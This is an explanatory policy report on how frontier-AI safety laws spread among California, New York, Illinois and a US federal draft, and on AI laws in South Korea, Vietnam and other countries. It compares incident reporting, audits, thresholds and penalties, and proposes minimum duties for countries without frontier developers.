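- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
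- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The compact is not currently binding. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles. The G20 also works by consensus and its declarations have no legal force, so any text that both the United States and China accept may be weaker than the Paris Call. Burnham has acknowledged that AI may advance too quickly for governments to wait for the summit, in which case some would have to introduce safeguards without knowing what others will do.

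## How did safety rules for frontier AI spread among American states?

California passed the first American state law on the safety of frontier models in September 2025. New York passed the second that December, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the third on 6 July 2026. The three laws share long identical passages, and most of the duties in them began as policies that AI companies had written for themselves.

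### From company policies to California's law

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities. If testing showed that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to strengthen its protections before going further. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Each company chose its own tests and danger thresholds and could change them at any time.

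Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks of this kind. The Seoul commitments kept the thresholds and added a pledge not to develop or release a model at all if the company could not keep its risks below them. This spread the practice to companies that had no framework yet. But each company still set its own thresholds, and no authority could penalise a company for breaking its promises.

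The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models gave a regulator, the AI Office, a role. A company that signs the safety chapter must send the office its framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. It must always examine four risks (biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and normally use outside evaluators. It may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable, though it still decides what counts as acceptable. It must also report serious incidents, within five days if someone steals a model and within ten if someone dies. The code requires less publication than the Seoul commitments, because companies need only publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

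California had first tried a stricter law. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 followed their report. An analysis for the California Legislature calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach very light-touch. The Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that SB 53 became law after significant changes that powerful AI developers had asked for.

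The findings in California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) describe published safety frameworks as a best practice that the major developers had already adopted. The legislature made them compulsory because not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The findings don't mention the EU. The EU's code and SB 53 both built on company frameworks at about the same time, so their similarity doesn't show that California copied Europe.

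SB 53 kept the framework itself. A large developer must describe its approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, protection of unreleased models against theft, and the use of outside evaluators. California also strengthened the companies' practice:

- The framework must be public, apart from redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security.
- The developer must follow it, and must not make false or misleading statements about it.
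- The state receives regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models that the developer uses internally.
- Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers without losing their jobs.

California did not make the Seoul pledge not to release a model that is too dangerous a general rule. The pledge binds a company only if the company's own framework contains it. California also left out two parts of the EU code. A developer has to describe how it uses outside evaluators but does not have to use any, and it does not have to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

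### Making companies keep their own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety plan but sets no minimum level of safety for that plan. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague promises. For example, one company might promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons and to delay the release if the model scores above a stated level, while another promises only "appropriate testing". If neither runs the test, the first has clearly broken its plan and could have to pay up to $1 million, but the second can argue that it judged testing unnecessary.

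A company can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval, though it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Publication has some value, since journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the versions. Before the law, a company could have dropped a commitment without explanation.

Starting from industry practice also has advantages. Legislators knew that companies could carry out the duties, because several were already doing so. Most large developers would have little extra work to do, so the state had little reason to fear that they would leave. In the earlier two-state example, this corresponds to a small investment loss. The law can also keep a company from abandoning its safety policy under pressure from competitors, and it covers companies that never had one. But the most careful companies change little when the law requires what they already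 do, so the gain in safety comes mainly from the less careful ones.

### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The act was closer than SB 53 to the bill Newsom had vetoed. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). An earlier text from the New York State Senate also required developers to describe their tests in detail and to write their safety protocol precisely enough for an outsider to check whether they had followed it.

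Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the RAISE Act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In December she sent legislators her own version. It crossed out the whole act and replaced it with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53, sources who had seen the document told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). This is much stronger evidence of copying than similar wording alone.

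The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats even California's introductory findings. Like California's law, it describes its own state as "leading the world" in AI and cites wildfire forecasting as an example of AI's benefits, a more natural choice for a Californian drafter.

According to City & State, legislators won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Governor Hochul's draft had replaced with California's 15 days. Developers must also report an incident once they reasonably believe it has happened, instead of waiting until they are certain. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas California asks how they "approach" them. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

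Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* compares the original RAISE Act with the final version. The final version dropped the ban on deploying dangerous models and cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original bill covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computation, while the final version puts its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, as California does. According to City & State, some developers raise billions from investors while earning little, and the original test would have covered more foreign developers, such as Chinese companies with lower revenues.

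The rewrite also improved on the original in some ways. The original did not require a public report for each new model, and its safety protocol was less specific about governance and safeguards than California's framework. New York then added provisions that California lacks: an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers, fees from large developers to fund it, and a power to require further reports without new legislation. Developers must also tell the office who owns them.

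### The three state laws compared

The Illinois column is based on law firms' summaries of the signed law and on the Senate-passed version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need yearly revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York; university research is exempt | The same thresholds as California |
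| Published framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | How it "handles" the same topics, "in detail" | California's wording, from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
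| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

The three states also share some gaps, because New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word. Under all three texts, a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If human hackers directed an attack that shut down a power grid with a model's help, the harm would generally fall outside the definition.

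The theft of a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. If criminals had stolen a model but not yet used it, the developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states under this definition, although the EU code asks for a report within five days. California's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that also includes damage to property, so broader wording was available.

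The penalties also have a gap. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to those with revenue above $500 million. A start-up with a very capable model and revenue of $400 million must report, but these clauses provide no fine if it doesn't. The New York legislature's original test was based on spending and would have covered such a company if it had spent enough on computation. New York introduced the gap when it replaced that test with the copied revenue threshold.

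### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois took its whistleblower rules from California, and its 72-hour deadline, higher fines and ownership disclosure from New York. It also added a yearly audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a significant new obligation absent from the other two laws. California and New York had both considered requiring audits but left them out of their final laws. A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts of the RAISE Act included audits too.

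Under the Senate's version, a large developer must hire an auditor experienced in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, where it has departed from them, and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

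The audit addresses a weakness in the other two laws, which mostly rely on a developer's own account of what it has done. An auditor can ask for the results of a test that a company says it ran. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the Senate's version has no licensing system to exclude lenient auditors. The auditor also mostly checks whether the company has a proper framework and follows it, so it can truthfully report that a company complied even if the tests the company promised and ran were too easy.

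Illinois also tried to protect the audit from weaker federal rules. All three laws let developers meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal rule. In California and New York this option covers only incident reporting. The Illinois Senate's version lets a developer satisfy the entire act this way, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

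### The federal draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its section on frontier models builds on the same basic requirements as the state laws. It calls for a published framework from developers with revenue above $500 million, a report for each new model and protection for whistleblowers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

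The draft goes further than Illinois on audits. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or used obsolete methods. Auditors would also assess whether a developer's framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, so a company could no longer pass just by carrying out easy tests. But the draft would protect auditors from claims for losses that an audited model causes, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

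The draft uses California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. It would leave in place state laws on the use or deployment of AI, general laws, and people's ordinary right to sue. If Congress passed the draft as written, developers would probably face stricter audits than Illinois requires but have five times as long to report most incidents as New York allows.

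The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). On 23 July its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), which includes audits, incident reporting and uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By 17 September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

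The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the draft is more demanding than EU law because the EU lets companies declare their own products compliant. This is true of many high-risk systems, but frontier models fall under the EU's separate rules for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code of practice for those models normally have to use outside evaluators, so the difference is smaller than the paper suggests.

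### Bills that reuse California's text

When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Some legislators have used it to draft different laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate bill from SB 315, would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a plan. The quoted wording comes from SB 53, but the Illinois plan would have to cover child protection as well as public safety, and the requirement would also apply to large chatbot providers that don't train frontier models. Utah's legislature considered a similar combination in 2026, and the White House opposed it.

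Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly borrows from the EU more directly. It would treat a developer as having met certain duties if the developer agrees to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. A legislature that does this doesn't need to copy the EU's text, and its law changes whenever the EU's requirements change.

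The Future of Privacy Forum also names Michigan as a state with a similar bill. Legislators there introduced it in June 2025, before SB 53 had its final text, so it can't simply be a copy of the finished law.

### How researchers detect copied text

Nobody can compare more than a thousand bills by eye, so researchers use software. A common measure is *cosine similarity*. The software counts how often each word occurs in two texts, *a* and *b*, and treats the two lists of counts as arrows in a space with one dimension for each word. It then measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction:

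similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows, so a long bill doesn't score higher just because it has more words. The score runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions.

The phrases "report incidents within 15 days" and "report incidents within 72 hours" each have five different words and share three, so their cosine similarity is 3 / (√5 × √5), or 0.6. "Developers may release unsafe models" and "developers may not release unsafe models" share five words, so their similarity is 5 / (√5 × √6), or about 0.91. The second pair scores much higher, although one sentence permits what the other forbids. Researchers can use high scores to choose which bills to read side by side, but a high score can't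 show that two bills impose the same duties.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), which the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University released in January 2026, used a different method. Software compared bills sentence by sentence and counted the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into another. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model's sentences had a match of 80% or more. This method accounts for word order and can show which parts a drafter left out. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, for example, followed a civil rights group's model bill almost sentence by sentence but omitted its section on data security.

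### Why the studies find so little copying

Pham and colleagues examined 1,804 state and federal AI bills from January 2023 to April 2025. They looked for text from three model bills:

- 12 bills were highly similar to the model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.
- Nine were highly similar to one that the software company Workday had reportedly developed.
- Four were highly similar to one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that writes model laws for states.

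*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper from April 2026, examined more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that states rarely copied each other's bills, and when they did, they mostly copied definitions. Legislators often reused text from bills in their own state.

Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray found in 2019 that less professional legislatures, which have shorter sessions, lower pay and fewer staff, copy more of other states' text. This seems to make the frontier laws even more surprising, because California, New York and Illinois had the means to write their own. California and New York have two of the most professional legislatures in the country, and Illinois's is also well staffed.

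Part of the explanation is what the studies counted. Pham and colleagues' sample ended before any of the three frontier laws took its final form, and none of their three model bills was about frontier models. About 30% of the bills in their sample concerned task forces, which legislators can easily write without a template. The conference paper's sample also ended before New York and Illinois had settled their final texts. States introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025 alone, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, so even a study that included all three frontier laws would still find that copying is rare. Those laws matter more than their number suggests because they apply to the companies with the most capable models.

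The older finding concerns copying to save effort, but New York's legislature had already written and passed its own detailed bill. As President Trump prepared an order against state AI laws, the governor sought to replace that bill with text copied from another large state. The copied text was easier to defend than a new one because it was already law and developers had largely accepted it. Copying also appeals more to legislators when every state regulates the same few companies. Unlike schools and local police, which differ from state to state, a frontier developer offers much the same model everywhere and prefers to write one safety framework for it.

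The frontier laws fit one result of the conference paper, because their definitions changed least. New York and Illinois changed deadlines, penalties and supervision but kept the meaning of "catastrophic risk".

### A floor or a ceiling?

Supporters of the New York and Illinois laws see SB 53 as a minimum that each state can raise. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, said the final version proved that SB 53 was a first step and "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry had claimed it was. The later measures support his view, since New York shortened the reporting deadline and created a supervisor, Illinois kept the deadline and added audits, and the federal draft would have had auditors judge the frameworks themselves. A common base also lets later legislators concentrate on what to add instead of arguing again about definitions.

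Companies may apply the stricter additions nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models in those states and everywhere else. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California. David Vogel described this pattern for car exhaust rules as the California effect, though the strictest rule on each point may now come from another state.

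The case for a ceiling rests on what happened to New York's first bill. SB 53 gave Hochul a complete law to offer in place of the legislature's text, one that another large Democratic state had already passed. Otherwise she would have had to negotiate over the legislature's text, write her own or veto the bill. City & State reports that she treated SB 53 as her best offer. The ban on deploying dangerous models and most of the penalties disappeared. Whether people in New York are less safe as a result depends on what she would have done without California's text. It gave them more protection if she would have vetoed the original bill, but less if she would have signed a modestly amended version.

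The later laws have mostly tightened procedural requirements, such as how soon a developer must report and who checks its documents. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would both have prohibited the release of models that were too dangerous, but none of the three states has such a ban. The federal draft comes closest to a substantive standard, since auditors would judge whether safeguards are adequate, but its sponsors don't mention a general ban on releasing models with inadequate safeguards in their summary.

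If SB 53 is a minimum that states will build on, California is likely to eventually adopt New York's deadline or Illinois's audits, and some state is likely to reconsider a limit on releases. If the June version of the federal draft became law, states would have to wait three years before enforcing most such changes.

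## Do borrowed laws leave out the most capable models?

Of seven countries outside the EU and the United States with AI legislation in force, only South Korea has a safety duty specifically for the most capable models. The other six regulate particular uses of AI or mainly promote it. A parliament that wants such duties can easily borrow existing text, as New York and Illinois did from California.

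### Which provisions travel

The columns for Peru, Japan and El Salvador largely follow a survey by the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine, and the Uzbek column follows law firms' summaries. A "no" in these columns may only mean that a summary left the provision out. For example, the Ukrainian survey's entry on South Korea omits the country's duty for the most capable models.

| | South Korea | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Uzbekistan | Peru | Japan | El Salvador |
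|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | No | Yes | Yes | Only decisions by AI alone | Yes | No | No |
| Risk tiers | One "high-impact" class | Three | Three | No | Three | No | Left to an agency |
| Labels on AI content | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | General transparency duty | No | No |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Only above the threshold | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No | No | No | No |
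| Incident reports to the state | No separate report for each incident | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Outside testing | Voluntary | For listed systems | Audit for the "trusted" list | No | Data audits | No | No |
| Penalties | Up to 30 million won | Left to the government | Fines | Fines for misusing personal data | Through existing agencies | No | No |

Risk classes are the most widely copied feature. Four of the seven countries have them, and El Salvador's new AI agency has to create a system for assessing risk. They may spread easily because drafters can adopt the idea of risk levels without the EU's detailed requirements. Three countries ban a list of uses, and three require labels on AI-generated content. Most countries provide for penalties, but the amounts are small or the government still has to set them.

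The duties that governments have copied least often are those that would reveal a dangerous model. Only Vietnam requires companies to report serious incidents to the state and requires outside testing before some systems go into service. Only South Korea has a compute threshold. The Ukrainian researchers describe bills in Bolivia, Chile, Costa Rica and Ecuador with risk levels or bans like the EU's, but mention no duties for general-purpose models in any of them.

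### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) explains why the act resembles the EU's law. Park, a law professor, advised the government against the EU's approach and later worked with the presidential AI council, so the paper is partly a participant's account.

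According to Park, the science ministry wanted a law quickly and authority over a technology that other ministries were competing to regulate. A single law for all sectors suited both aims. The ministry also needed the support of civil society groups and progressive members of parliament, who favoured strict safeguards. The term "high-impact AI" came from Canada's bill, which lapsed eleven days after the Korean vote. The chair of parliament's judiciary committee argued for passing the law and fixing any unfinished parts later.

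The drafters mainly took from the EU the idea of placing heavier duties on riskier systems. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, lists ten areas where a system can be high-impact, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring, loans and school assessment. Companies that provide such systems must manage risks, explain results where technically feasible, arrange human oversight and keep documents. They must also tell users when a service runs on high-impact or generative AI, and label AI-generated content.

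Civil society groups had asked for the EU's bans, but the drafters left them out, as the law firm Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) noted. The drafters also left out the compulsory assessment before sale. Companies only have to "endeavor" to assess a high-impact system's effect on fundamental rights.

The ministry then narrowed the law through a decree and guidelines. Hiring software is high-impact only if it fully automates the process, and the ministry said in January 2026 that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars qualified. The ministry also counts a company that buys hiring software as a "user" whom the developer must protect, but doesn't count a rejected applicant as one. Park considers this a basic mistake, and the presidential council has told the ministry to prepare amendments.

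The duty for the most capable models is in Article 32. If a system's training took more than a set amount of computation, its developer must:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- set up a system to monitor and respond to safety accidents
- submit the results to the science ministry

The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and adds two conditions. The system must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore falls under the EU's presumption of high-impact capabilities but not under Article 32. In early 2026, no Korean model reached the Korean threshold. Park cites outside estimates that put a few American models above it, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 4.

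This duty also has sources outside the EU. Park traces it to the declarations of the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and partly to California's SB 1047. A commentary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, also compares Article 32 with that bill, which California's governor had vetoed three months before the Korean vote. Korea's parliament did not adopt the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models, and Article 32 doesn't mention outside evaluators, protection against theft or a public safety framework. The ministry's guideline adds detailed requirements, which Park describes as rigorous but too ambiguous.

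South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of the maximum in California's SB 53. The ministry can fine a company that ignores a corrective order, refuses an inspection or fails to appoint a required local representative, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A large developer would hardly notice such a fine, but the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which could cost the developer far more.

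For now, the ministry rarely uses these powers. In December 2025 it rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to pause fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, describes a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry will generally neither investigate nor fine companies, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. The ministry may therefore not investigate compliance with a duty meant to prevent disasters until after one has happened.

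IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the period will end in January 2027 at the earliest, but that officials may extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported that Korean civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would harm their competitiveness.

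### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's law covers more systems than South Korea's and follows the EU Act more closely, but it has no duty specifically for frontier models. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 429 of 434 deputies voted for the law.

The government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows how much Vietnam's law shares with the EU's. Both distinguish the provider of a system from the deployer that uses it at work and from the people it affects. Under Vietnam's law, a system is high-risk if it could significantly harm people, the public interest or national security, and medium-risk if people might not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. All other systems are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the science ministry of any medium-risk or high-risk ones.

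The draft that ministers presented in November 2025 also had a banned class of "unacceptable-risk" systems, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*. The final law instead lists prohibited acts. Two of them, manipulating people through deception and exploiting vulnerable groups, resemble EU bans. The list does not mention social scoring, emotion recognition, crime prediction or live facial recognition by police. It includes acts that the EU's list lacks, such as disabling human oversight, hiding information that the law requires companies to disclose, and spreading false content that could seriously harm national security or public order.

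In Vietnam, a high-risk system must pass an assessment before anyone puts it into service. For systems on a list that the prime minister issues, a registered or recognised outside body must do the assessment. Providers of other high-risk systems can do it themselves. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and can then seek repayment from the provider or developer. This helps victims, who can claim from a local hospital or bank instead of suing a foreign company.

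The incident rule is one of the law's most useful parts for frontier safety. It applies to systems at every risk level, and an event counts as a serious incident even if it only creates a risk of significant harm. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must report too, so the state may hear about an incident even if a foreign developer says nothing. But the rule covers only events "during the operation" of a system. If thieves copied a model from a developer's servers before its release, the developer could argue that no reportable incident had occurred. The law also sets no fixed deadline for reports, and it leaves the details of reporting and the fines to the government.

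The law covers general-purpose models only as something Vietnam should build. The state is to invest in them as public infrastructure and prioritize research on them, but no article requires their developers to test them for dangerous capabilities or protect them against theft. The government could partly fill this gap without amending the law, because Vietnam defines high risk by the harm a system could do, while the EU's Annex III mostly goes by intended use. A chatbot that could help someone attack a power grid arguably fits Vietnam's definition. The prime minister could put such systems on the list for outside assessment, though few assessment bodies anywhere could do this work.

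Both countries also exempt national defence and security. Vietnam's exemption covers activities "dedicated solely" to those purposes and to cryptography. Both countries may have copied the exemption from the EU, since neither has the EU's constitutional reason for it, but either government might have wanted it anyway.

### Why drafters leave out duties for frontier models

One possible reason borrowed laws leave out general-purpose models is that drafters worked from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no chapter on them. If so, countries that used the final Act should have copied its chapter. The social scoring ban in Kazakhstan's law follows wording from the final Act, but the law has no such chapter.

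The evidence from Vietnam is stronger. Like the EU's final definition, Vietnam's definition of an AI system mentions adaptation after deployment and "explicit or implicit objectives", and its law uses the term "general-purpose" for AI models. Vietnam's drafters also seem to have known South Korea's law. South Korea defines AI as "the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities", and Vietnam as "the electronic execution of human intellectual capabilities". Both then list learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and understanding of language, in the same order. Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese legal site, described the Korean law in October 2025, two months before Vietnam's vote. So Vietnam's drafters probably had access to two laws with duties for highly capable models, and they included neither set of duties.

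At most, the 2021 proposal partly explains why older drafts leave out the most capable models. Members of South Korea's parliament introduced one AI bill as early as July 2021, but by the time parliament passed the law in 2024, drafters had added a duty for frontier models from other sources.

Another possible reason is that most countries have no frontier developer to regulate. This explanation fits Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Peru, but it fits South Korea less well, because South Korea adopted a threshold that none of its own companies had reached. The lack of a domestic developer above the threshold may even have made the duty easier to pass. The ministry spent a year reducing the burden of the high-impact rules, which would have affected companies across the Korean economy, but Park reports that it changed little in the frontier rules because they applied to so few developers.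 South Korea may also have been preparing for frontier developers of its own, since Korean companies may still reach the threshold and the government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers.

Enforcing frontier duties also requires rare expertise. A ministry that receives a developer's risk assessment needs someone who can tell whether the tests were good enough. South Korea's government asked its AI safety institute to prepare the guideline on Article 32. Vietnam's drafters did include a duty that needs specialists, since they made outside assessment compulsory for some systems. But people who can check medical software are much easier to find than people who can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons.

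South Korea has both more developers and more expertise than Vietnam or Kazakhstan, so the available cases can't separate the effect of lacking developers from the effect of lacking expertise. Illinois is a partial comparison, because it adopted California's frontier rules and added audits even though most leading American developers have their headquarters in California. A state can therefore see value in such duties without being home to the developers. However, Illinois has a large market in the same country as the developers, and its audit rule makes companies hire the experts. Drafting records from countries that considered a frontier duty and rejected it would be better evidence.

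Industrial policy may be another reason. Vietnam's leaders want domestic general-purpose models, so they may be reluctant to put duties on companies that don't exist yet. Some drafters may also never have heard of these duties. The Ukrainian survey, for example, leaves them out.

When borrowed laws lack duties for frontier models, this evidence suggests it is mostly because governments left out a chapter that was in the EU's final Act. Possible exceptions are laws whose drafters relied on the 2021 proposal or an incomplete summary instead.

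### Does a country without developers need these duties?

The case against these extra duties is that if EU rules lead a developer to fix a dangerous capability before release, people who use the same model in Tashkent and Lima are safer too. A second set of tests in Uzbekistan would add little, and the officials who read the results would have less time to inspect hospitals and banks, where AI can do harm that no foreign regulator will notice. The duties might also drive the developer out of a small market.

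This argument works best for testing before release and for protection against theft, because a single competent regulator can secure most of the benefit for everyone. It depends on the regulator doing its job and caring about harm abroad. California has no duty to protect people in Peru, and Congress may override some state laws. A country that relies on foreign supervision has no say in whether that supervision gets weaker.

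This argument is harder to make for downloadable models. A developer's home state can require tests before release, but it can't recall copies that people elsewhere already have. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. If a company in Almaty does this and sells the result to local customers, the original developer may never know, and Kazakhstan's authorities are the ones in a position to stop the company. Duties on the original developer don't help much either. Under South Korea's guidelines for high-impact AI, developers should give information and training to the businesses that supply their systems, but Park points out that this is hardly possible for a model that anyone can download.

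Local misuse is a weaker reason for imposing duties on frontier models. If someone in Hanoi uses a chatbot to plan fraud, Vietnam needs police and criminal law, and a compute threshold in its AI law would make no difference. But the police need to know what available models can do, and they could learn this from test results.

Developers might also move to countries without frontier duties, which would fit CEPA's wider warning about strict AI rules. They would still have to follow EU rules for any model they sold in the EU, but not for models they used only internally outside it. Moving would be expensive, and none of the sources discussed here documents a frontier developer doing so to avoid these duties. If one did, the new host country would have no frontier rules ready, and the developer would already be a valuable employer when parliament began to debate them.

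The strongest reason to have some duties is that countries without them may learn of incidents last. Suppose thieves steal a frontier model that could help them break into bank networks. A developer that follows the EU's code of practice must tell the AI Office within five days. Kazakhstan's AI law doesn't require the developer to tell Kazakhstan, even though the thieves could attack a bank in Almaty as easily as one in Paris. The AI Office might pass on a warning, but Kazakhstan's AI law gives the country no right to one.

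### Minimum duties for a country without developers

A country without a frontier developer doesn't need its own version of the whole EU chapter. It mainly needs information, someone to contact and the power to act in an emergency. A short list of duties could cover this:

- **Incident reports:** A developer with many users in the country sends the authorities a copy of any serious incident report that it files with another government, at the same time. The duty should include thefts of models and dangerous events before release, which Vietnam's definition may miss.
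- **Local reports:** Organisations that use or modify a model report serious incidents themselves, as in Vietnam. This is especially important for downloadable models, whose developers may not know who uses them.
- **A contact person:** Large foreign providers name a representative who has to answer the authorities' questions.
- **Existing test results:** Developers share the safety documents that they already prepare for the EU or California, so that local officials don't have to order new tests.
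- **Emergency suspension:** An authority can order a service to stop while it investigates a serious danger.

South Korea requires a foreign company to name a local representative only if it is above a certain size or has been fined under the law. The company qualifies by size if it has yearly revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million Korean users in the last quarter of the previous year. The rule covers OpenAI and Google, according to the Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. A smaller country copying the rule would need lower thresholds, or could count users as a share of its population.

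These duties would add little to a developer's costs, because most of the documents already exist. Governments would still need a few officials who can read a report and warn hospitals, banks and network operators in time, though neighbouring countries could share a team. A parliament could also pass a testing and security duty that takes effect only when someone trains a frontier model in the country. It would cost nothing until then, and a developer looking for a place without rules would know about it before moving.

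## Do copied rules go out of date and stay in force?

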